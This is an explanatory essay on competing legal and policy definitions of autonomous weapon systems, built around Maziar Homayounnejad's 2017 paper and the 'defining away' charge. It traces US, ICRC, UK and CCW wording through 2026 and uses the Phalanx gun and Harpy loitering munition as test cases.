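# Maziar Homayounnejad on the meaning of "autonomy" in military weapon systems

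## How weapon autonomy was defined before 2017

An autonomous weapon system, in the most common usage, is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Armed forces have had weapons that do this in narrow circumstances for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. In 2017 Maziar Homayounnejad, then a doctoral researcher in law at King's College London, wrote a working paper on what "autonomy" means in military weapon systems. At the time, people disagreed about whether these existing weapons counted as autonomous or whether the term applied only to far more intelligent machines that nobody has built. At least four serious definitions were in circulation by then, from the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the UK Ministry of Defence and the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, and they differed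 on whether weapons already in service qualified.

### Why lawyers needed a definition

The campaign to ban autonomous weapons began before there was agreement on what they were. Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban in November 2012, and a coalition of campaign groups formed to press for one in April 2013. In November 2013 the states party to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, agreed to take up the subject. Delegates from more than eighty states met in May 2014, and several said the terms needed clarifying. Rebecca Crootof (2015), in *The Killer Robots Are Here*, complained that the participants were talking past each other. Political scientists associate "autonomy" with self-government, philosophers with moral independence, and engineers with how often a machine needs help from its operator.

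None of those meanings is much use for a treaty, because states that agree to limit a class of weapons have to know which of their own weapons belong to it. The law of armed conflict is also based on the assumption that a human ultimately decides whether another person lives or dies. If a machine picks the target, responsibility might rest with the operator, the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer. Crootof therefore wanted a legal definition to mark the point at which a human no longer makes that decision.

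### Kinds of machine, and the human "loop"

Engineers had supplied terms for describing autonomy, but these combined several different properties. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), a working paper for a Washington think tank, clarified them. "Automatic" machines respond to their surroundings in a simple, mechanical way, like a toaster or a tripwire. "Automated" machines follow more complex rules, like a programmable thermostat. Some people reserve "autonomous" for machines that direct themselves or learn, and whose behaviour nobody could predict directly by inspecting the code.

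The "loop" terms describe the operator's position. With a human "in the loop", the machine performs a function, then waits for a person before continuing. With a human "on the loop", it runs by itself while a person watches and can step in. With a human "out of the loop", nobody can intervene. A landmine is one of the simplest weapons, but it has nobody in the loop once laid, so it ranks low for complexity and high for independence. Scharre and Horowitz add that the task matters too, because a mine and a toaster both work unattended from a simple switch but carry very different risks. In their view, calling a machine "autonomous" without naming the task is meaningless.

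The classes also lack clear boundaries. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), a report on an expert meeting held that March, records one speaker's view that "automated" and "autonomous" systems do not differ technically, since both can operate without human intervention after activation. All three speakers in that session agreed that no clear line separated the two.

Using the environment to separate automatic from autonomous machines does not help much. Noel Sharkey, a professor of robotics at Sheffield, calls a robot automatic if it works in a structured setting and autonomous if it works in an open one. Crootof objected that the same gun would then change class whenever its owners moved it, and asked what would count as a "structured" environment in a war. The loop terms blur because a machine can act too fast for its supervisor to intervene, which leaves a person who is formally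 on the loop out of it in practice. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that a supervisor's power to override may be worth little when the machine makes its decisions in nanoseconds. Scharre and Horowitz reprint the passage.

### The US Directive of 2012

The American drafters mostly avoided the question of complexity and asked who chooses the target. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), usually called Directive 3000.09, took effect on 21 November 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) described it as the first policy announcement by any country on fully autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre had led the working group behind it, and the text stood until the department reissued it in January 2023, as Scharre (2023) notes. Its glossary has three classes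 of weapon:

- An autonomous weapon system is one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator".
- A human-supervised autonomous weapon system is a subclass of these, whose design gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable.
- A semi-autonomous weapon system is "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that a human operator has selected.

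Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous depends on who selects the target. The glossary defines selection as the "determination" that a particular target, or a specific group of targets, "is to be engaged". A semi-autonomous weapon may therefore acquire, track and identify potential targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot, as long as a person decides which targets to attack.

A weapon's class affected how it was approved. Three kinds of weapon could go through the ordinary procurement process: semi-autonomous weapons; human-supervised weapons that defend a crewed base or vehicle against sudden or overwhelming attack, so long as they do not select humans as targets; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of jamming, against equipment. Anything else needed approval from two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint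 Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary could waive these requirements, except for the legal review, in cases of urgent military need. The Directive did not cover mines, cyber systems or unguided munitions. It did not ban any weapons, although people sometimes read it as a ban.

Crootof thought this was the best definition available, but she saw a problem with how it treats homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. The Directive counts these missiles as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the seeker, once activated, will detect only the targets the crew intended. She quotes the physicist Mark Gubrud, who called this clause a loophole that the Terminator could walk through. An autonomous weapon would also work within human constraints, so she questioned why these constraints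 should count as human selection of a target.

Another weakness of the wording is that it defines an autonomous weapon by what the machine can do, but a semi-autonomous one by what people intend it to do. A missile that can find its own targets arguably meets both definitions if its crew fires it only at chosen targets. Scharre and Horowitz fixed this in 2015 by putting "intended" into both definitions. Crootof instead made capability decisive.

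### The ICRC and the UK

The ICRC came to define autonomous weapons more broadly. In November 2013 one of its lawyers, Kathleen Lawand, still associated a "truly autonomous" weapon with mobility and some form of artificial intelligence, in a statement that Crootof quotes. For its first expert meeting, in March 2014, the ICRC described autonomous weapons simply as weapons that can independently select and attack targets. By 2016 it had a full working definition: "Any weapon system with autonomy in its critical functions." The critical functions are selecting, which means to "search for or detect, identify, track, select", and attacking, which means to "use force against, neutralize, damage or destroy". Under this definition, a weapon that does both without human intervention is autonomous, whether its owner calls it "highly automated" or "fully autonomous". The ICRC (2022) kept the core of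 this definition in its later position paper.

The ICRC deliberately made its definition broad because it reasoned that all the weapons covered raise the same questions about whether they can attack within the law, whether anyone can be held accountable for a violation, and whether it is ethically acceptable to let them attack independently. Including existing weapons meant that they could provide evidence about where the limits should lie. Some participants in 2016 replied that a category containing weapons which states already regard as lawful was too broad to regulate. That is a fair objection to a treaty text, but the ICRC had said that it was not using the definition to establish a prohibition. The definition excludes remote-controlled weapons and drones whose only autonomous function is navigation.

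In *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), the UK Ministry of Defence set a very high threshold for autonomy. It acknowledged that people often used "automatic" and "autonomous" interchangeably, even of the same aircraft, but it distinguished sharply between them. An autonomous system must be "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction" and able to choose among several courses of action without depending on human oversight. In passages that Crootof quotes, the ministry added that such systems would in effect be "self-aware". A machine that logically follows rules but lacks human levels of situational understanding is only automated, however complex the rules.

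Under this test, a weapon that found, chose and killed targets by itself, and even learned during use, would still count as automated. At the 2016 meeting, Lieutenant Colonel John Stroud-Turp of the ministry called it extremely unlikely that technology would ever produce a system capable of understanding intent. He also said that the UK had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. That commitment rules out very little if such weapons may be impossible to build. Article 36's *The new UK joint doctrine note, definitions of autonomy, and human control*, a campaign group's response, similarly argued that a "narrow and futuristic" definition let the government avoid discussing weapons that were close to development. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), which replaced the 2011 note in August 2017, says that the UK's definitions matter because they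 are tied to its policy on autonomous weapons and its reading of international law.

### Crootof's legal definition

Crootof wanted a definition of autonomous weapon systems that fell between a landmine and a self-aware robot. She defines such a system as one "capable of independently selecting and engaging targets" based on "conclusions derived from gathered information and preprogrammed constraints". The requirement that it act on conclusions excludes purely reactive devices. A mine that explodes under pressure is therefore automated, but it would have autonomous capabilities if it processed the signal to determine whether a child or a tank had set it off, and exploded or not depending on the result. She admits that critics could, with some justification, call this distinction arbitrary, since both mines act without human help after activation.

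Under the words "capable of", a weapon that could select and engage targets on its own is autonomous even if its crew always keeps it in a more restricted mode. She compares it with a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that can clean one spot its owner picks or find its own way around a whole room. It is the same machine even if the owner uses only the first setting. A weapon can still count as autonomous when a human presses a button to approve each shot. To avoid this, the operator must have enough time to evaluate the target, its military significance and the likely incidental effects. She regards the weapon as effectively autonomous if the operator has only seconds to approve a shot.

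Under this definition, many armed forces already have autonomous weapons. Crootof concludes that the class cannot be inherently unlawful, since states use some of these weapons lawfully. The inference is valid, but it depends largely on the definition including existing weapons. Scharre and Horowitz held that any definition that covers many existing weapons "is almost certainly wrong", because it misses what is new about the weapons people fear. A campaigner could accept that a missile-defence gun is lawful and still want a ban on machines that hunt people.

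### Phalanx and Harpy

Phalanx is an American 20 mm gun that gives a ship its last defence against missiles and low-flying aircraft. It entered service in 1980, and some 25 navies use it, including Britain's. When it detects an object, it checks whether the object is approaching, could manoeuvre to hit the ship and is travelling within a set speed range. If so, it fires. A crew member can override it.

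Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, in effect a slow cruise missile that waits for a target. Its crew launches it towards a broad area, where it flies a search pattern. When it detects a radar that matches its programmed criteria, it dives into the radar and destroys it. The crew does not know in advance which radar it will attack.

| Definition | Phalanx | Harpy | Deciding words |
|---|---|---|---|
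| US Department of Defense | Human-supervised autonomous | Autonomous, unsupervised | "select"; "ability to intervene" |
| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | "select"; "attack"; "without human intervention" |
| UK Ministry of Defence | Automated | Automated | "understanding higher level intent" |
| Crootof | Autonomous | Autonomous | "capable of independently selecting" |

The Directive names neither Phalanx nor Harpy, but Scharre and Horowitz list Phalanx as human-supervised and treat Harpy as fully autonomous, because operators can override Phalanx but not Harpy. A weapon like Phalanx would be exempt from senior review because it is supervised and defends a crewed ship against fast attacks. An American version of Harpy would need senior review twice.

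The Directive does not say how specific a "specific target group" must be, so someone could argue that Harpy's crew has selected one, namely all radars of certain types in the area. Scharre and Horowitz answer by comparing Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. HARM is in the air for about four and a half minutes, so it is useless unless the crew fires it at a radar they already know about. Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours. The two might carry equally simple sensors, but they differ in how much the human knows at launch. This distinction seems right for these two missiles, though it leaves open how to classify a weapon with, say, twenty minutes of fuel.

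The ICRC has no separate class for supervised weapons, so both examples fall within its definition. Its disagreement with Washington is over homing missiles. The ICRC lists the AIM-120, an American air-to-air missile, as a weapon with some autonomy in its critical functions, because "select" in its definition includes searching, detecting and tracking. Under the Directive's narrower meaning, the pilot selects the target by deciding which aircraft to attack, so the missile is semi-autonomous.

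The British saw Phalanx as a clear example of automation, and Stroud-Turp used it to illustrate a system that follows predefined rules with predictable outcomes. No British document cited here classifies Harpy, but under the 2011 wording it is almost certainly automated, because it matches signals against a programmed list and does not understand its commander's purpose. Nobody can predict which radar it will hit, and the ministry did say that an autonomous system's individual actions may be unpredictable, but Harpy still lacks the understanding that the definition requires. Nor is it an "unmanned aircraft" in British terms, because it was designed to deliver a warhead and not to return. The government could therefore say, consistently with its own definition, that Britain had no autonomous weapons, even though Royal Navy ships carried Phalanx.

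## What Homayounnejad's 2017 paper argues

According to the biographical note to his later blog post, *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*, Homayounnejad was at the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's and mainly studied how the law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons, with a second interest in arms control.

According to its title, the paper is a note on the "Sense and Scope of 'Autonomy' in Emerging Military Weapon Systems", with remarks on "The Terminator Dilemma". A version came out in July 2018 in *Autonomy in Future Military and Security Technologies*, a short collection that Joshua Hughes edited for Lancaster University. Hughes later cited it in his doctoral thesis for the charge that some governments are "defining away" the problem of autonomous weapons.

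That citation does not show which definition of autonomy Homayounnejad adopted, what he thought of Directive 3000.09 or the ICRC's wording, or how he would have classified Phalanx and Harpy.

### Defining the problem away

Hughes (2020), in *Law, life, death, responsibility, and control*, presents the charge that a government reserves the word "autonomous" for highly sophisticated machines. It can then answer difficult questions about autonomous weapons, such as who is responsible for a mistaken attack, by saying that no such weapons exist. Meanwhile, the weapon that prompted the question stays in service as an "automated" one.

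Hughes is referring to the British requirement of 2011 that an autonomous system understand higher-level intent, and to China's requirement that it be able to develop its understanding of its surroundings. He cites Noel Sharkey's warning that machines may never reach such a high threshold. Only the British definition was available to Homayounnejad in 2017, since China submitted its position paper to the CCW talks in April 2018. Tom Watts, a researcher at Royal Holloway, University of London, made a similar complaint to a parliamentary committee in his *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, objecting that the British definition set a standard for autonomy that machines might never meet.

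The charge against the British definition is that it covers no existing weapon and so leaves nothing to discuss. This charge is effective, and it does not depend on any view of how the machine works inside. But it gives little help in choosing a replacement, because the American, ICRC and Crootof definitions all cover at least one existing weapon, even though they disagree about homing missiles and landmines.

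It can also be reasonable to define a class of weapons that nobody has yet built. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* calls autonomous weapons a candidate for preventive arms control, meaning limits that states agree before a weapon spreads. Such a treaty might well define a category that includes no existing weapons. The British definition is harder to defend on this ground, because the ministry's own representative doubted that technology would ever produce a weapon that met it.

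A better defence is that the label matters less than the charge implies, because existing law applies to a weapon whatever its owner calls it. States party to the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, for example, have to review the legality of any new weapon, "automated" or not. Hughes devotes most of his thesis to arguing that existing law, flexibly interpreted, can regulate autonomous weapons in most cases. If he is right, a government that defines the problem away still has to obey the rules on targeting. It avoids the discussion of whether those rules are enough, along with any new treaty that uses its definition. That is a smaller advantage, but probably still worth having for a state that wants to keep its options open.

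### Other criteria that shrink the category

A definition can have the same effect without requiring human-like intelligence. China's 2018 paper also treated indiscriminate effect as a characteristic of autonomous weapons, which Hughes calls another attempt to define the issues away. Inherently indiscriminate weapons are already unlawful, so a ban limited to them would add little. An accurate machine that chose its own targets would fall outside the discussion.

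France in 2016, the Netherlands in 2017 and China in 2018 proposed that a weapon is autonomous only if humans cannot intervene or communicate with it during its mission. Hughes objects that two weapons could then carry out nearly identical attacks and belong to different classes because one of them was within radio range. He prefers to ask whether an operator actually intervenes. His objection is sound as far as the machine's behaviour goes, but a working radio link can let someone stop a mistaken attack, and that seems relevant to a legal debate about human control.

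Hughes argues that a weapon can be autonomous even if its outcome is predictable. Belgium proposed in 2017 to use predictability as the dividing line, and much of the worry about these weapons is that they might do something nobody expected. Hughes gives the example of an autonomous weapon that a commander sends against an enemy naval convoy. The commander can foresee that it will destroy warships, but not the order in which it will attack them or how many munitions it will need. A definition that required an unpredictable outcome would exclude this weapon, even though it chooses every target itself. Hughes therefore accepts the 2011 British note's description of a system whose overall activity is predictable but whose individual actions may not be, although he rejects the note's threshold.

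Hughes uses the common definition, based on selecting and engaging targets. It depends on which tasks people have handed over to the machine and ignores how the machine performs them, which is where it is most open to criticism. Two weapons might both select their own targets, one by matching signals against a fixed list and the other with software that keeps learning after deployment. Hughes does not think the second could create its own category of target. He compares it with an image-recognition program trained on cats, which might come to classify a lion as a cat but could not form the category "dog" without being taught. But he concedes that if a system learns in service from data its programmers have not seen, they may not know what has changed or how the change affects the rest of the system. In a weapon, even a small widening of a category could lead the system to classify a civilian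 lorry as a military one.

The functional definition puts both weapons in the same class. That is defensible if the class is only used to identify weapons that need scrutiny, because reviewers can then consider learning separately. But the definition would be a poor basis for a rule that treated every weapon in the class alike.

### Phalanx and Harpy under the charge

Britain classifies Phalanx as automated, and the wording of its definition implies the same label for Harpy. Both weapons can choose what to attack, but the definition removes them from the debate. If the "defining away" charge is right, these classifications are evidence of that fault. The charge does not change the classifications under the other three definitions.

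The functional definition is hard to apply consistently. Hughes says that an operator's ability to intervene is irrelevant unless the operator uses it, so Phalanx should count as autonomous whenever it fires without its crew intervening. Yet he names Harop, a later relative of Harpy with a range of more than 500 kilometres, as the first autonomous weapon system, and mentions Phalanx only among weapons with "some form of autonomy". Phalanx was in service long before Harop, so by his own definition it has the better claim to being first. The Arms Control Association likewise describes defensive guns of this kind as precursors to autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that they can engage targets without a human pressing the button.

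Perhaps these writers hesitate because Phalanx is defensive and shoots mostly at missiles. Those are good reasons to regulate it more lightly than a machine that searches for targets over a wide area, but they don't show that a human selected the target.

### The Terminator dilemma

The second half of Homayounnejad's title recalls the "Terminator conundrum", a phrase that General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, used in 2016. The phrase was in wider use by August 2017. *Deployment of Weaponized Artificial Intelligence and the "Terminator Conundrum"* (2017), an article that the US defence information centre DSIAC republished, used it to mean the question of when people should hand control of lethal weapons to artificial intelligence.

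Paul Scharre's "Terminator dilemma" differs from Selva's conundrum. In a set of briefing slides, Scharre (2018) used that heading for the question of what to do if an adversary lacks one's own scruples about such weapons. A country might settle Selva's question by keeping a human in charge of every attack and still face Scharre's when its enemy does not. Homayounnejad's title fits either meaning, and the similarity between "dilemma" and "conundrum" is not enough to show that he meant Selva's.

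The adversary's version is harder for a government that wants to hold back. Hughes points out that the faster of two evenly matched opponents can make more attacks in the same time, and that a machine that needs no radio link can keep fighting when the enemy jams communications. He also cites the philosopher Alex Leveringhaus, who argues that using an autonomous weapon can be permissible when the alternatives carry a greater risk of military defeat. A government that expects its enemy to automate could invoke that exception fairly often.

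Speed also has dangers. Scharre's slides list accidents in which the same failure recurs across many systems, and unintended escalation of a crisis. Hughes gives a Cold War example in which Soviet early-warning equipment mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for an American missile attack. Protocol suggested a massive nuclear response, which a machine built to respond immediately would have launched, but a human noticed that the data looked unusual and did not follow the protocol.

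## How the paper was used and how official definitions changed, 2018 to 2026

After 2017 Homayounnejad turned to specific legal problems raised by autonomous weapons. In 2018 the Transnational Law Institute at King's published his paper on drone swarms, which he summarised in his blog post on the explosive remnants of war. An attacker who sends a swarm expects the defenders to shoot down most of the drones. Those that fall without exploding stay on the battlefield after the war, where children may mistake them for toy aeroplanes. Homayounnejad examined three existing instruments that might help, chiefly Protocol V to the CCW. This requires whoever controls the territory to clear unexploded munitions once the fighting ends, and whoever used the munitions to keep and share records of their use. Most of these duties carry caveats such as "where feasible". He argued for reading the caveats narrowly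 for swarms, because drones with GPS, cameras and radio links can do much of the record-keeping themselves.

In the post, "autonomously" describes how the drones move as a group. They regroup after losses, or scatter to avoid detection and come together again just before they strike. Homayounnejad did not think the thirteen drones that attacked two Russian bases in January 2018 were a true swarm, because each seemed to fly independently by GPS. His test for a swarm is coordination, so a group of drones could pass it even if a human chose every target. A single Harpy would fail it, even though it selects the radar it attacks. The post does not define an autonomous weapon, and its argument hardly needs a definition, because an unexploded drone is equally dangerous whoever chose its target. The post therefore does not show whether his view of the term had changed.

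He also wrote a guest post for Lawfire, a blog at Duke University, based on research at King's and South Texas College of Law. In *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack*, he asked whether the precautions the law requires of an attacker are "mere rules" or a legal principle. The brackets in the title suggest he thought the question arose for attacks in general.

Few later writers on definitions seem to have taken up the 2017 paper, although its "defining away" charge has lasted. Hughes cited the paper for that charge, but he had also edited the collection that carried a version of it, so his citation is weak evidence of a wide readership. The philosophers Björn Lundgren and Nathan Wood do not cite it in their long survey, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), but they make much the same complaint about Britain, whose strict definition, they write, "appears to be designed to satisfy a political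 aim".

### The British, American and ICRC revisions

Britain's 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft kept the requirement that an autonomous system understand higher-level intent, and added that the UK had no "fully autonomous weapon systems" and did not intend to develop any. In 2022 the Ministry of Defence replaced it with a doctrine on air power. Lundgren and Wood describe the new definition as softer, though still narrower than the American one. The UK now states that it has no "armed autonomous aircraft systems". This narrower assurance is easier to defend because it covers only aircraft, so it can be true even if the Phalanx guns on British ships count as autonomous.

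The US Department of Defense reissued Directive 3000.09 on 25 January 2023. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, called this the first major update since 2012. The directive now defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator"; the earlier wording was "a human operator". It also replaced "human-supervised" with "operator-supervised". In the department's own account, *DoD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) wrote that the core "remains unchanged" and that new technology, a reorganised department and a changed security environment had prompted the update. Human Rights Watch (2023) welcomed some additional design constraints and review requirements but called other amendments "problematic", particularly those to definitions and terms.

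Dropping "human" would matter if software could count as an operator. If a control program approved every shot by a group of armed drones, the drones would be autonomous under the 2012 wording because no human would have intervened. Under the 2023 wording, someone could argue that the program was their "operator", so they were not autonomous and did not need senior review. The argument is strained, because an operator is ordinarily a person, and the program and the drones together would still make up a weapon that selects and engages targets by itself. The change probably makes little difference to which weapons the Directive covers, though the drafters could have kept the word without any drawback.

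A bad definition can also do less harm in the Directive than in a treaty. The Directive only determines which weapons need extra scrutiny, as an article in Lawfare explains, so the worst direct result is a missed review.

The United States still used the 2023 wording as its definition in November 2026, when Lundgren and Wood made it their main example of what they call the "standard view". Pressure to revise it has grown as the Pentagon puts more AI into weapons. In July 2026, Tan argued for an update instead of a complete rewrite in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

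Lundgren and Wood also place the ICRC's 2021 position within the standard view, alongside the American definition. The ICRC had not raised its threshold since 2016, and its definition still covered weapons that armed forces have had for decades, including missile interceptors and missiles that home in on radars. Phalanx and Harpy are therefore classified the same way under the ICRC and American definitions as when Homayounnejad wrote.

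### The wording in Geneva

The largest change came in the CCW's group of governmental experts, which works by consensus and so needs wording that every state, including the United States and Russia, can accept. In July 2024 its draft, which Article 36 (2024) reproduced with comments, came close to the American definition, describing a weapon that "after activation, can select and engage a target" without further intervention. By December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" while no human operator intervenes.

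Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, recorded how the chair explained these edits. They replaced "user" with "operator", removed a passage defining "lethal", and restored "identify". There was concern that "identify" would narrow the category. A government might claim, for instance, that its weapon identifies nothing because the crew has already told it what to look for. The chair therefore added a sub-paragraph under which a weapon stays in the category even if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)".

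The group argued over this passage almost to the end. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists the chair's suggestions on this paragraph, number 25, dated 31 August 2026, and another draft of the whole report dated three days later. In the final version, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, a lethal autonomous weapon is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with fatal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The Geneva text explicitly refers to a human operator, whereas the American drafters had dropped the word "human" three years earlier.

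Shortly before the group was due to adopt the report, the chair put on record how it understood the paragraph. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that "capable of" governs everything that follows, including the manner of engagement, and that a weapon's design purpose and primary function are irrelevant. The group had considered proposals based on those two criteria but adopted none. In 2015, Crootof had treated capability as decisive, while the American think-tank authors Scharre and Horowitz preferred intention. The experts took Crootof's position. Phalanx is mainly meant to stop missiles, but it appears to qualify under this reading because it can also fire at low-flying aircraft, which may have people in them.

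Lundgren and Wood think the result is far too broad, because a weapon that only ever shoots at missiles is still "capable of" killing if the debris lands on a town. They are right that "lethal" excludes very little when read this way. But the paragraph only describes a category. Being in it does not make a weapon unlawful, and states already using missile defences lose little by admitting that those systems are covered.

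The chair also clarified the phrase "specific group of targets", which resembles the one in the American Directive that had left room for argument about Harpy. The chair said it means a grouping that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If they give the weapon a class of targets and the weapon works out which members to attack, as Harpy does, it remains within the characterisation. A homing missile that a pilot fires at an identified formation of aircraft would apparently fall outside, which puts the CCW closer to the US position than to the ICRC's on the one kind of weapon that had divided them.

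This text makes it much harder for a government to define the problem away than the British wording of 2011 did, because it doesn't require the machine to understand anything. It still leaves governments another way to avoid the problem, since the December 2025 draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems" later. Turkey was ready to join the consensus but stressed that the paragraph was descriptive and did not prejudge future understandings. It also opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty.

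There may be no such treaty for some time. States have a fairly detailed description of an autonomous weapon but no agreed binding rules, and the CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without opening negotiations. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", and that states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status they left unsettled. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributed the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States and Russia.

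### Definitions made to suit a purpose

Academics were also trying to improve on the official definitions. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard compared those of states and international organisations and proposed their own, which Lundgren and Wood quote in full. It combines autonomy, adaptability, human control and purpose. They define an autonomous weapon as an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It may also be able to change its "transition rules", which govern how it moves from one state to the next. People deploy it to exert kinetic force on a physical object or a human being, and it can identify, select or attack the target by itself. A human may be in, on or out of the loop.

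Lundgren and Wood reject nearly every part of this definition. "Kinetic force" leaves out autonomous jammers and cyber weapons. Defining a weapon by the purpose of its deployment means that a missile-armed drone is not an autonomous weapon when it is sent out only for surveillance. It also means that a self-driving car becomes one if an insurgent uses it to ram the gates of a base. These are good objections, since a lawyer reviewing a weapon needs a class that does not change from one mission to the next. Their objection to "agent" is weaker. They argue that agency implies being able to take responsibility, which would restrict the class to science fiction, but engineers use "agent" for quite simple software.

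Lundgren and Wood's most serious charge is that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition is not neutral. They argue that nobody can properly test a weapon that rewrites its own rules, so it could not pass the legal review that the First Additional Protocol requires, and its users could not be sure of limiting its effects. A definition that made all autonomous weapons like this would settle the legal debate in advance. But Taddeo and Blanchard wrote only that an autonomous weapon *may* be able to change its transition rules. They require that it can change its internal states, which ordinary software does whenever it updates a stored value. Phalanx presumably does this each time it revises its estimate of where a missile is heading. The definition therefore seems to cover more weapons than Lundgren and Wood suppose, and many of them could be lawful. The "or" in "identify, select or attack" widens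 it further, because a missile that needs no help to attack a target its crew has chosen would seem to qualify.

Lundgren and Wood propose starting with a broad definition and adding terms to suit each purpose, instead of looking for a single definition. The broad definition covers any machine-based weapon that, once switched on and "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets with no human input at the time. "Machine-based" excludes soldiers and animals, such as the bats that American researchers hoped to load with incendiaries in the Second World War. This exclusion probably clears up little confusion among diplomats. The words "if properly functioning" are more useful, because without them a weapon with a temporary fault might fall outside a rule about what weapons "can" do.

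A drafter adds to this base whatever matters for the purpose, such as whether the weapon targets people or objects, whether it can move, or whether it operates in a swarm. One addition specifies which functions are autonomous, using a standard military sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. In their view, a machine that tracks a target a human has already identified is much less troubling than one that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a human.

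Phalanx and Harpy both fit the base definition, but the additions would distinguish Phalanx, which sits on a ship, from Harpy, which moves and searches a wide area. The American rules on senior review already reflected part of that difference, but the ICRC's single category did not.

Another addition is the level of autonomy. Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale, with purely mechanical devices at one end and full moral agents at the other. They say machines only ever "execute processes", so in one sense all machines are automatic. This is a sensible description, but their template refers to "autonomy of level n" and leaves the drafter to supply the scale. Anyone writing a ban or a review procedure would have to choose a value for n, which would restart the old dispute. A government could also pick the additions that exclude its own weapons. Lundgren and Wood ask everyone involved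 to be open about their political aims, but that may be too much to expect in an arms control negotiation. Still, a government whose ships carried Phalanx could not accept their base definition and claim to have no autonomous weapons.

### Whether to separate automated from autonomous weapons

Some lawyers and officials will still want a sharp line, because a treaty or review procedure has to give a yes or no answer. A line based on learning would also single out the weapons hardest to test. Lundgren and Wood refuse to include learning in their base definition, but they accept that a narrower definition could pick out weapons that learn in service, which they consider "worth pre-emptively banning". Phalanx would remain permitted, so governments could discuss the machines that worry them far more without having to defend a familiar naval gun.

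The ICRC wrote in 2019, in a passage Lundgren and Wood quote, that there is "no clear technical distinction between automated and autonomous systems". Scharre had reached a similar view in Just Security in 2014. He observed that no weapon then in use came close to being autonomous in the sense of teaching or directing itself, but he doubted that anyone could sort weapons by complexity, or that complexity was the most important distinction to make.

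Sorting weapons by the human's role also has problems. Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that many existing weapons meet several of the American definitions, depending on their operating mode. Its example is C-RAM, which shoots down rockets, artillery shells and mortar bombs. C-RAM is presumably semi-autonomous when the crew selects each target and supervised when it fires by itself while they watch. Crootof's solution, which the CCW experts have in effect adopted, was to classify a weapon by the most independent thing it can do. This answers the objection but makes the class of autonomous weapons larger.

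For a general definition, the case against the automated/autonomous line is stronger. An investigator can usually establish whether a person chose the target, but nobody has explained how complex a machine must be before it stops being automated. The concern about learning is legitimate, but a specific rule can address it, as in the December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS. Under that draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A separate provision prohibits using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law requires.

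The same draft would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can make by itself. Under such rules, less depends on how a weapon is classified. A definition based on target selection has to group a weapon that has twenty minutes of fuel with either Harpy or the short-lived HARM missile, whereas a limit on duration and area can treat the twenty minutes as a matter of degree. The commander would have to justify that duration given what else was in the area.
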